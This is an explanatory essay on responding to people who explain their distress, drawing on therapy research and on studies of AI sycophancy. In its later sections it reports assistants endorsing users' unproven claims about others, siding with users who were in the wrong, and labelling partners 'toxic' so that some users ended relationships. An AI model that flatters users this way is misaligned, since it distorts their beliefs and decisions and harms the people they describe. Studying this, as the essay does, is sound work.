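A feeling about something specific is probably easier to reframe than a general low mood. Meyers, Hu and Tamir (2025), in *Cognitive Reappraisal is More Effective for Regulating Emotions than Moods*, reason that reappraisal changes what a feeling is about, and a mood isn't about anything specific. On that view, an assistant could help someone who dreads Thursday's meeting more than someone who has felt low for months, as the speaker in example C may have. This is a recent finding from one group of researchers.

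Skill also matters. Ford and Troy report that people who were good at reappraisal had fewer depressive symptoms the more they tried it, while people who were bad at it had more symptoms the more they tried. Depression could itself make people bad at reappraisal, so practice may not help as much as this suggests. A listener can supply an interpretation that an unskilled person wouldn't have found alone, but the person still has to believe it.

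The two conditions that matter most in example D are that nothing can be done about the trouble and that the reinterpretation doesn't play down a wrong. These also have the weakest evidence. The first lost much of its support when the daily-life study failed to replicate, and the evidence for the second is mainly correlational. But even without a trial, an assistant can see the risk of soothing someone who could still act. *Psychological Resilience*, a 2022 review, cites a study suggesting that reappraisal could interfere with health-related behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some fear of infection was useful.

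A listener's most promising approach is to accept the feeling and then add a fact the person didn't have. Nils and Rimé's experiment supports this, but it had only about 22 people in each group and used a film rather than events from participants' own lives. The approach also requires the listener to know such a fact. The researchers gave the friends in that study true information to pass on, but an assistant seldom has such information about a user's partner or employer.

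## How can a doubt be raised without provoking resistance?

A listener with no new facts to offer can still ask questions, and how they ask may determine whether the other person reconsiders or resists. Addiction counsellors have studied this for decades, because many people deny that they drink too much. In the 1960s and 1970s, many American counsellors believed they had to break down that denial. White and Miller (2007), in *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, retell a 1983 newspaper story about an executive whose company surrounded him with critical colleagues and threatened to fire him. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director told him to shut up, explaining, "Alcoholics are liars, so we don't want to hear what you have to say."

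### How motivational interviewing works

The psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing as an alternative. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, trace it to an unexpected finding in one of his early trials. Supervisors had ranked nine counsellors by how much empathy they showed to problem drinkers. The ranking accounted for two thirds of the variation in how much clients drank six months later, far more than the type of treatment did.

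The method assumes that the client is ambivalent. Suppose a man wants to stop drinking and also wants to carry on. A counsellor who gives in to the righting reflex tells the man why he should stop. The man has heard those reasons before and half agrees with them, but because the counsellor is now arguing for stopping, he argues for carrying on. He says that he never drinks before six, and that his father drank more and lived to 90. Miller thought that people partly learn what they believe by hearing what they say, so this man might leave more attached to drinking than he arrived. The counsellor should therefore get the client to voice the reasons for change.

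A counsellor does this mainly by asking open questions, which can't be answered with a yes or no, and by listening reflectively, which means guessing what the client meant, saying it back as a statement and waiting to be corrected. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counsellors, illustrates both with an invented client, Jerry, whose wife thinks he drinks too much. The counsellor repeats the wife's worry and asks what concerns Jerry himself. He soon mentions that he has trouble remembering things and finds this frightening.

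When Jerry adds that he isn't an alcoholic, the counsellor doesn't challenge him. In a second version, the counsellor proposes an assessment to find out whether he is, and Jerry replies that he didn't come for that and doubts counselling will help.

According to the guide, reflective listening lets a counsellor be supportive without agreeing with what the client says, so it is useful for validating a feeling without endorsing an explanation. But a reflection can also introduce a cause the client didn't mention. In one of the guide's examples, a client says he drinks because he is lonely, and the counsellor answers that he drinks because it is hard for him to make friends. The client may instead be lonely because his wife has died.

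Counsellors also ask permission before they give information or advice. An assistant could ask the student in example A, "Would it help if I told you what tends to make revision work?" Because she can refuse, she has less reason to resist.

### Counsellors who confronted drinkers

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) compared confrontational counselling with a style based on reflective listening. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up in one of the two styles or to a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles. In the confrontational sessions, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change, and confronted any resistance. In the other sessions, they listened reflectively and drew out clients' own worries.

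Clients whose counsellors used the confrontational style resisted about twice as much and gave about half as many reasons for change. The researchers assigned clients to a counselling style at random, so this is good evidence that confrontation caused the resistance.

The study is better known for finding that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. The correlation was 0.65, so confrontation accounted for about 42% of the variation in drinking. But nobody assigned clients to different amounts of confrontation. Counsellors may well have confronted the heaviest drinkers most, or those who most strongly denied having a problem, and these clients might have gone on drinking whatever the counsellor said.

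The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, but with about 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Clients who had the check-up cut down more than those on the waiting list. The study therefore shows that arguing with people makes them argue back, but only suggests that it makes them drink more.

Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch had already found something similar in 1985. They had therapists alternate between directing clients and reflecting what they said, and clients resisted more when they were being directed. Since these were the same clients in the same session, differences between clients can't explain the result.

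Confrontation doesn't always do harm, and who does it probably matters. *Relatives’ Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use* cites research in which people experienced confrontation by family and friends as supportive, especially if they were drinking or using drugs heavily. It went badly when the relationship lacked trust, care and respect. An assistant has had no time to earn that trust from a user it has just met.

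### What later research found

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies of 3,025 people, mostly drinkers and drug users. Raters listened to recordings and counted how often counsellors used skills that motivational interviewing recommends, such as open questions and reflections, and how often they did things it advises against, such as confronting, warning or giving unsolicited advice. They also counted clients' "change talk" (reasons to change) and "sustain talk" (reasons not to).

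| What the studies related | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recommended skills and change talk | 0.55 |
| Recommended skills and sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Discouraged behaviour and sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Sustain talk and a worse outcome | 0.19 |
| Change talk and a better outcome | About 0 |
| Counsellor's empathy and a better outcome | 0.04 (could be chance) |

Counsellors who confronted, warned or gave unrequested advice heard more reasons not to change from their clients, and clients who gave more of those reasons did worse later. Both links are weak. Even if both were causal, together they would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 (0.16 × 0.19) between these counsellor behaviours and a worse outcome.

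Clients also gave more reasons not to change when counsellors used good technique, which the theory had not predicted. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of both, but Magill and colleagues think that skilled counsellors also make it safe to discuss reasons for and against changing. A user who defends her explanation after a gentle question may therefore be thinking aloud, and an assistant needn't treat this as a failure.

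The empathy result is very different from that of Miller's early trial, which had only nine counsellors. But raters judged most counsellors in the newer studies to be good at empathy, and it's hard to measure the effect of a quality that nearly all of them have. A later meta-analysis, *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019), found that some kinds of change talk and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others, so simple counts may miss part of the link between talk and outcomes.

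Timing seems to matter too. Miller and Rose describe a trial in which adding one session of motivational interviewing to drug treatment made no difference overall. The manual, which Miller had written, required counsellors to give clients feedback partway through the session and ask for a commitment at the end, whether or not the clients were ready. Clients who later did badly had been talking themselves towards giving up drugs, but their commitment fell at those two points.

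### An explanation is not a habit

SAMHSA tells counsellors who use motivational interviewing that they can't draw out reasons for change until they and the client have agreed on a specific behaviour to discuss. Problem drinkers usually have mixed feelings about drinking, but most people who explain their suffering don't have mixed feelings about the explanation. The man in example D isn't torn over whether his employer discriminates against him, so he has no doubts for an assistant to draw out.

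Counsellors can also be fairly sure that a heavy drinker should drink less, and the method is openly meant to get him to do so. An assistant seldom knows which explanation of a user's suffering is true. If it reflected back only the user's doubts about her theory, it would be steering her towards its own guess while appearing only to listen.

One of the guide's sample replies shows how this could go wrong. A client complains that her husband nags her about drinking and calls her an alcoholic, and the counsellor reframes this by telling her that he really cares. He may, but the counsellor has never met him. If an assistant gave the same reply in example B, it would be vouching for a man who may be dangerous.

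The method transfers better to decisions about what people might do about their troubles, because many people are ambivalent about those decisions. The student in example A may want to resit the exam and also dread it. The speaker in example B may be torn about leaving, and the man in example D may be torn about making a complaint. An assistant could ask him what he would hope to gain by complaining and what worries him about it, without questioning his account of his employer.

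### Helping someone examine a belief

Socratic questioning does deal with beliefs. The psychologist Christine Padesky warned in a 1993 talk that therapists often use it to change clients' minds when they should be guiding discovery. A therapist who already knows the answer asks questions that lead to it, and may miss a better one. She described four steps, which an assistant could follow with example A:

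1. Ask for facts the person knows but isn't thinking about. "How did your other exams go this year?"
2. Listen to the answer, including anything unexpected.
3. Summarise. "So you passed four, and failed the one you'd revised for in two days."
4. Ask what the person makes of it. "How does that fit with the idea that you're stupid?"

The student might instead answer that she failed all five. The third step would then be much bleaker, and an assistant that had asked sincerely would have to accept that and perhaps ask what help she had been getting. Padesky (2019) later renamed the method Socratic dialogue to stress that the two people work together. She also now thinks it works best combined with action, so the student might learn more from a practice paper than from another question.

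Raising a doubt without provoking resistance is among the hardest skills for therapists to learn, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. They often slip into "provided discovery", in which they tell the client what to conclude. A question can do this too, as in "Could it be that you just didn't revise enough?"

Justin Braun and colleagues (2015) had observers rate how much therapists used Socratic questioning in the first three sessions of cognitive therapy with 55 depressed adults. After sessions with more questioning than usual for that client, depression tended to fall further by the next session. Each standard deviation of extra questioning went with an additional drop of about 1.5 points on a 63-point scale. This held whether or not client and therapist were getting on well.

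Comparing each client's sessions with one another rules out the explanation that some clients were easier to treat. But a client who was already improving may have been more ready to examine her thoughts, which would encourage the therapist to ask more questions. Researchers would have to assign the amount of questioning at random to find out whether it caused the improvement.

*Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021) examined which of these clients benefited. Questioning predicted improvement more strongly among those who were too pessimistic about their future, and among those who weren't taking antidepressants. Both differences were small. If the difference for pessimistic clients is real, the most promising thing to ask the student about is her claim that she always will be stupid.

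### Pressing the point when the relationship is strained

Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996), in *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, studied 30 depressed clients in cognitive therapy, some of whom also took medication. Clients did better when they had a good working relationship with the therapist and were emotionally involved in the sessions. They did worse when the therapist focused more on how distorted thoughts were causing their depression.

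The researchers went back to the sessions to find out why. When a client doubted the treatment or seemed annoyed, some therapists had argued harder for the cognitive explanation. This appeared to worsen the strain between them and give the client more reason to object.

With only 30 clients and no random assignment, the study can't show that pressing the argument caused the harm. Clients who weren't improving may have complained more, and their therapists may then have tried harder to persuade them. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the confrontation study, where the helper also treated disagreement as a reason to repeat the argument. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, found that therapists' statements correlated with better outcomes in some cases and worse ones in others, so no type of remark is likely to be safe at all times.

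Castonguay (2004) argues that the way cognitive therapists handle strains with a client may limit how well the therapy works. He and his colleagues developed a version of cognitive therapy in which the therapist stops pressing, asks what has gone wrong between them and looks for what is right in the client's complaint. If a user writes, "You're not listening," an assistant could similarly reply, "You're right, I went straight to other explanations. What did I miss?"

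### "It was my fault"

Survivors of violence often blame themselves, and therapists have a well-tested way of questioning this. In cognitive processing therapy, which Patricia Resick developed for rape survivors, patients first write down why they think the event happened. The therapist looks for beliefs that keep them from recovering, such as "It was my fault because I let him in". The therapist then asks the patient what she knew about him at the time, what else she could have done, and what would probably have followed. The therapist also asks whether she meant for this to happen, and who did.

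These questions separate things that people often confuse when they blame themselves. Someone can take a risk without intending harm, and she can see a danger in hindsight that wasn't visible at the time. Even if she did notice a danger, the decision to rape her was his. Patients later learn to ask themselves the same questions on worksheets.

In 2008 Resick and colleagues published a trial of 150 women with post-traumatic stress disorder after physical or sexual violence. They randomly assigned the women to the full therapy, to only questioning their beliefs, or to only writing detailed accounts of the trauma. All three groups improved a great deal, and the women who only questioned their beliefs improved more than those who only wrote accounts. Working on beliefs seems to have helped more here than in Jacobson's trial with depressed patients, where adding it to behavioural activation made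 no difference.

But these women had asked for treatment and saw a trained therapist for weeks. Doubting their explanation also relieved them of blame, whereas doubting example B would take away the speaker's reason for blaming someone else. And some guilt is deserved. If a driver killed a cyclist while texting, a therapist who talked him out of all responsibility would be helping him believe something false.

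An assistant that tells an assault survivor "It wasn't your fault" is right about who committed the crime. But she has probably heard it before, and she may think the assistant doesn't know what she did. Asking "What do you blame yourself for?" lets her say what she thinks she did. The question could also bring back memories of the assault, so she should be free not to answer, and an assistant shouldn't attempt a full course of therapy based on such questions in a chat.

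### How people react when someone dismisses a feeling

Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011) had participants do a stressful task and talk about how they felt, and randomly assigned them to hear either that their feelings were understandable or that they were unwarranted. Those told their feelings were unwarranted reported more distress and had faster heart rates and sweatier skin.

Comparing these two replies can't show whether the kind one soothed people or the dismissive one upset them. In *The power of invalidating communication*, Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues (2016) emphasize the second possibility. They found that people who received invalidating feedback reacted emotionally, physically and socially as if to a threat. If that is the main effect, an assistant may gain more by avoiding dismissive remarks than by adding sympathy.

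In another experiment, students described a time when they had been intensely angry, for example about an unfaithful partner or a theft. Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* quotes some of the experimenter's replies, including "Of course you'd be angry about that" and "I hear what you're saying and I understand you feel angry." Students who heard replies like these kept more of their good mood than those whose anger the experimenter dismissed. The first reply comes close to agreeing that the other person deserved the anger, while the second only accepts the feeling.

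All these experimenters dismissed people's feelings. None of them accepted the feeling and questioned only its cause, as in "I can see why you're angry, but I wonder if he did it for another reason." So the experiments don't show that questioning a cause does the same harm. However, some clinicians consider it invalidating to tell people they have misinterpreted their own experience, and a user may well hear such a question that way.

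Research on marital arguments comes closer to example B. *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings could be the best* (Reynolds, 2020) describes work by Xi Tian and colleagues in which married people who had recently argued with their spouse imagined someone they knew offering one of several supportive messages about the argument. Messages that played down their feelings or told them how to react made them angrier and more inclined to reject the advice.

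### One conversation written twice

The following exchanges are invented, and both begin with the statement in example B: "I'm miserable because my partner is a narcissist."

In the first, the assistant contradicts her. It replies, "I'm sorry you're miserable, but narcissism is a rare disorder, and he may just be stressed." She writes that the assistant has never met him and that he fits every list she has read. It answers that those lists describe plenty of ordinary selfish people, and that most relationships have two sides. "So it's my fault," she writes, and closes the window.

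In the second, the assistant says, "That sounds miserable. What has been happening between you?" She writes that he won't speak to her for days if she disagrees with him, and that last week he took her bank card. The assistant replies, "He goes silent for days, and now you can't get to your own money. Are you ever afraid of him?" She says she sometimes is, when he's been drinking.

| | Contradicting | Asking |
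|---|---|---|
| What the assistant takes up first | The word "narcissist" | Her misery, then events |
| What it claims about her partner | That he may just be stressed | Nothing beyond what she reported |
| Who supplies the evidence | The assistant, by guessing | The speaker, who was there |
| What she has to defend | Her diagnosis, then herself | Nothing |
| What comes to light | Nothing new | Control of her money, and fear |

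The assistant in the first exchange may be right to question the word "narcissist". Narcissistic personality disorder is uncommon, and internet lists of its signs fit many people. But she used the word to sum up what he does, so she hears a correction of it as a defence of him. Telling her that "most relationships have two sides" makes this worse by hinting that she shares the blame. SAMHSA advises counsellors not to force a label on a client, and forcing her to drop one leads to the same kind of argument.

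The second assistant doesn't say whether her partner has a disorder, because either way she is afraid of him and he has taken her bank card. Its last question is a yes-or-no question, which motivational interviewing generally discourages, but a clear answer is useful when someone may be in danger. After she answers, the assistant should tell her how to reach a domestic abuse service, without first asking whether she'd like to know, and warn her that he might check her phone.

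Suppose she had instead answered the first question by writing that he forgets her birthday and looks at his phone during dinner. The assistant would then have some reason to doubt that "narcissist" is the best explanation, but no way of knowing. It could say, "It must be lonely to sit across from someone who's looking at a phone. Has he always been like this, or did something change?" If she says it started when he lost his job, she has found another possible cause herself. If she says he has been like this for 12 years, the assistant has learned that its own first guess, stress, was probably wrong.

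## What do AI assistants do with a user's explanation, and what follows when they agree?

Real assistants don't usually contradict a user as bluntly as the first invented one did. They mostly offer comfort and another way of seeing the situation, and in a sizeable minority of replies they also endorse the user's account. Researchers have counted these behaviours in thousands of replies but have seldom studied the people who receive them. The main exception is a set of experiments on personal quarrels, in which people whose AI took their side ended up surer that they were right, and less willing to make peace, than people whose AI criticized them.

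### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times. Once it had no special instructions, once the instructions told it to reply as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviours. For each behaviour, they judged whether it was present and, if so, how strong it was on a scale from 1 to 4. The behaviours fell into three groups:

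- Soothing: validating feelings, calming the person down, and affirming their worth.
- Reframing: offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, and disputing the user's view of who is to blame.
- Endorsing: stating the user's guess about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, and raising the emotional temperature.

Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93% of GPT-5.6's replies, each reframing behaviour in 68 to 85%, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40%. The model reframed far more often than it endorsed, though a single reply could do both.

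The instructions about its role changed this mixture. The table shows the change from replies written without instructions, in standard deviations.

| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more comforting, but the friend agreed more and the therapist questioned more. These average shifts were small. The share of replies that presented an unproven motive or outcome as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. The friend's replies weren't noticeably more heated, so a user couldn't have recognised the extra agreement by its tone. In example B, such a reply might calmly tell the speaker, "He only thinks about himself."

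People who were venting also got more endorsement than people who wanted advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The difference shrank only slightly when the researchers controlled for the length, mood and topic of the posts. This is a concern because someone who writes "he never cares" in anger may not fully believe it, yet may be the user most likely to be told it's true.

### Why endorsement is hard to notice

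Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults to test whether ordinary readers notice endorsement. Each read one post and its three replies without knowing that an AI had written the replies. Two raters with clinical training had already scored 60 of the replies and agreed on 30 instances of an endorsing behaviour. A majority of the ordinary readers who scored each reply noticed the behaviour in only 18 of the 30 instances (60%). With so few instances, the true figure could be anywhere from 42 to 75%. Readers found the three roles about equally helpful, with averages of 2.9 out of 4 for the friend and 2.8 for the therapist.

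The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement too. Chi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing but only 0.40 for endorsing, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.64. This may be partly because raters have to decide whether a claim is uncertain before they can judge whether a reply wrongly treats it as settled. If a user says her boyfriend shouted at her and the assistant replies that "he was aggressive", one rater may see a fair summary and another may see the assistant taking sides.

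Both trained raters agreed on the 30 instances, so these were probably among the clearer ones, and ordinary readers still missed 12 of them. But the low kappa is a reason to treat a reply's endorsement score as less reliable than its word count.

The study covers only the first reply to each post, and nobody in it received a reply about their own troubles. It shows how GPT-5.6 writes, but not whether its replies harm anyone. Chi and colleagues also acknowledge that endorsement isn't always a mistake. If the man in example D has a letter from his manager refusing him promotion because of his religion, an assistant would be right to call this unfair.

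### Advice before questions

How much an assistant tries to find out before it takes a position also matters. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, wrote a series of messages from two fictional people. One was caught between his girlfriend and his family. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The researchers gave the messages to seventeen licensed therapists, who typed their replies, and to seven chatbots.

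| Average | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots wrote more than three times as much, which helps explain why they made more suggestions. That length also makes it more striking that they asked so few questions.

Therapists who read some of the chatbots' replies noticed the same thing. A chatbot called Pi told the first fictional user that it was unfortunate his girlfriend had reacted with anger and threats, and that "you deserve to be with someone who respects and supports you". One therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend because Pi could know so little about her. Another pointed out that Pi couldn't tell whether the user had met her last week or three years ago.

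These chatbots date from May 2024, so the numbers are better evidence about past assistants than present ones. The fictional users also followed a script and never answered questions, so the study can't show that asking led to better advice. Therapists learn to ask before they advise, but a friend who heard the same story might have offered suggestions as quickly as the chatbots did.

### How often models take the user's side

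Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models approve of what users have done or are thinking of doing. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, on three collections of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice. People who answered them approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often.
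- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models approved of the writer's action in 51% of them.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent or forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of 47%.

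Press reports mostly repeated the paper's headline figure that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The article doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase, which would put the models' rate on the general requests at about 58%, or a gap in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%.

The rates for the first and third collections also leave out every reply that didn't clearly approve or disapprove. On the general requests, a typical model gave only about 885 clear verdicts, so most of its replies were excluded from its rate. An AI model sorted the replies. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this method misclassified some replies, and adds instructions to correct it. Under the amended instructions, for instance, a reply that criticizes somebody else doesn't count as challenging the user.

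The assistants often expressed approval in neutral-sounding language. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It credited him with a flattering motive that he may not have had, without saying he was right.

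### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the AI to side with the participant and another to disapprove.

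Afterwards, participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how much higher or lower people who got agreement scored.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
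| Their own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

The adviser's verdict affected how people judged the dispute. A friendlier tone made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, even though they trusted the adviser more when told it was human. The verdict had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, and many people described the agreeable AI as fair or honest.

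Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back, although some AI users want more disagreement. A company that judges its assistant by such ratings could therefore make it more agreeable without intending to, even if its rules forbid flattery.

This is much better evidence of an effect on people than counts of replies, because participants were randomly assigned to receive agreement or criticism. But none of the experiments had a neutral condition. The researchers had tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. So the differences in the table could come from agreement, criticism or both. Suppose a woman would have rated herself 5 out of 7 without talking to an AI. If an agreeable AI left her rating at 5 and a critical one lowered it to 4, the gap would be about the same as in the live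 chats.

It is also unclear who was right in the live chats, since the AI had heard only one side and took its position regardless. The people it criticized became less sure of themselves, but they may not have become more accurate. The researchers measured intentions right after a single conversation and did not follow up to see whether a friendship ended or anyone became more distressed.

### Flattery or tact?

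The research has drawn both support and criticism. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary published with it in the journal Science, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University was more doubtful in a later letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. His main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that strangers online or expert advisers may not show how people respond in ordinary relationships, where they also flatter each other. Meng also warned that a less flattering assistant may seem less empathetic.

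In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. As their standard, they had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because many users expect an AI to be impartial, and they got similar results when paid online workers made the judgements. They say it is still unknown whether a close friend would agree more or less than an AI.

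*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem: several common measures of sycophancy count validation and a positive tone against a reply, even when it tells the person they were wrong. In the study, an AI rewrote Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, so that each comment first acknowledged the person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on these measures. When 200 people compared the two versions, they preferred the rewritten comments and thought the person would be more likely to listen to them.

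This criticism is less serious for the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which the replies differed in their verdicts. But Isley and colleagues also cast some doubt on the verdicts of Reddit users. When both the top human comment and an AI had said the writer of a post was in the wrong, their participants disagreed 27% of the time. Some of the approval that Cheng and colleagues counted as flattery may therefore have been a reasonable difference of opinion.

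Isley and colleagues also tested models newer than the GPT-4o generation. They described each dispute to a model twice, once in the user's own voice and once as a neutral account of other people, and compared how much the model blamed the user. A score of 0.5 means it made no difference whose dispute it was, and a higher score means the model went easier on the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. An older open model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.56.

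That result is encouraging, but the companies have since released newer models, and the test covers only disputes about who was wrong. The test also can't detect bias that comes from having only one side of the story. If a woman leaves out that she shouted first, the neutral version of her story omits it too, so a model can treat both versions the same way and still be misled.

The good result was also fragile. Simply telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, so kinder wording came with more leniency. The score was 0.48 when Claude answered first and then reworded its answer to be more receptive. An assistant may do better to decide what it thinks before deciding how to say it gently.

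### Agreeing that a partner is a narcissist

The experiments concern approval of the user's own conduct, while the speaker in example B wants agreement about her partner's character, so they don't cover her case exactly. But the two often go together. If her partner is a narcissist, the quarrels are his fault and she has nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

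If her partner is merely inattentive, an assistant that agrees with her diagnosis might make her surer of it and less inclined to talk to him, and a relationship they could have repaired might end. But if he frightens her and controls her money, being less willing to apologise may protect her. In the experiments, willingness to repair a relationship counts as a good outcome, which is reasonable for most quarrels but not when a partner is dangerous.

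They also don't suggest that the assistant should criticize her. In the live chats, the alternative to agreement was an AI that disapproved of the user. No experiment tested an assistant that first asked what had been happening and then took a position.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for similar agreement in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. When they compared Claude's classifications with human ones, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale.

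They call someone disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals these things, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for them. Anthropic gives the rates in a summary of the research:

| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
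|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms doubtful claims or supplies false ones | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves it to Claude to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A "potential" distortion is a conversation of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation with a visit to a doctor, who has great influence over what patients believe about their health but may use it well. The researchers also couldn't check what users told Claude about other people, so a conversation in which Claude called a man abusive could count as a potential distortion even if he really was abusive.

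Severe cases are rare overall, but about 40% of the conversations involved software, where there is little to distort. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

The findings of Sharma and colleagues closely resemble example B. Distorted beliefs most often concerned what was going on in another person's mind. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with a belief the user already had, and much less often by inventing something. One of the less common patterns was a diagnosis, such as "he is clearly a narcissist". In romantic disputes, some users asked repeatedly whether they were wrong or their partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "gaslighting" and told users to leave, and some users acted on this and ended relationships.

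The researchers looked for signs of actual harm within the conversation, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the AI. The figures also rely on an AI's reading of one side of a story, so they are weaker evidence of harm than an experiment would be.

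### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. When there were signs that users had acted against their own values, a thumbs up was less likely than average, because many of them regretted what they had done. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average, presumably because they didn't feel deceived.

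Sharma and colleagues tested part of the idea that companies train their models to agree because users reward it. During training, developers use a preference model to predict which replies people would favour. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to lead it to take over the user's judgement, then used a preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the rest. On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither encouraged the problem nor did much to prevent it.

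The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, so the rise doesn't show that the models became more agreeable. The figures cover one company's product and come largely from its own staff, and other assistants may do better or worse.

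### Friends who go over the same problem

People reinforced each other's explanations before AI assistants existed. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose coined the term "co-rumination" for the way some close friends discuss the same problem again and again, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. In her survey of 608 American schoolchildren, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

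Rose and two colleagues later followed 813 children for six months. Among girls, co-rumination predicted closer friendships and a rise in symptoms, while among boys it predicted only closer friendships. Children who already had symptoms went on to co-ruminate more, so each may increase the other. Since nobody assigned children to co-ruminate, something else in their lives could also explain the link.

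Chi and colleagues think AI replies that comfort people and confirm their explanations could have similar effects, but they didn't test this. The comparison fits in one important way, because co-rumination feels supportive and strengthens the relationship, so neither friend has an obvious reason to stop. But unlike a friend, an assistant has no troubles of its own to discuss and doesn't get bored of hearing about the same boyfriend every night. A friend, unlike an assistant, may also meet the boyfriend and change her mind about him.

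### Delusions

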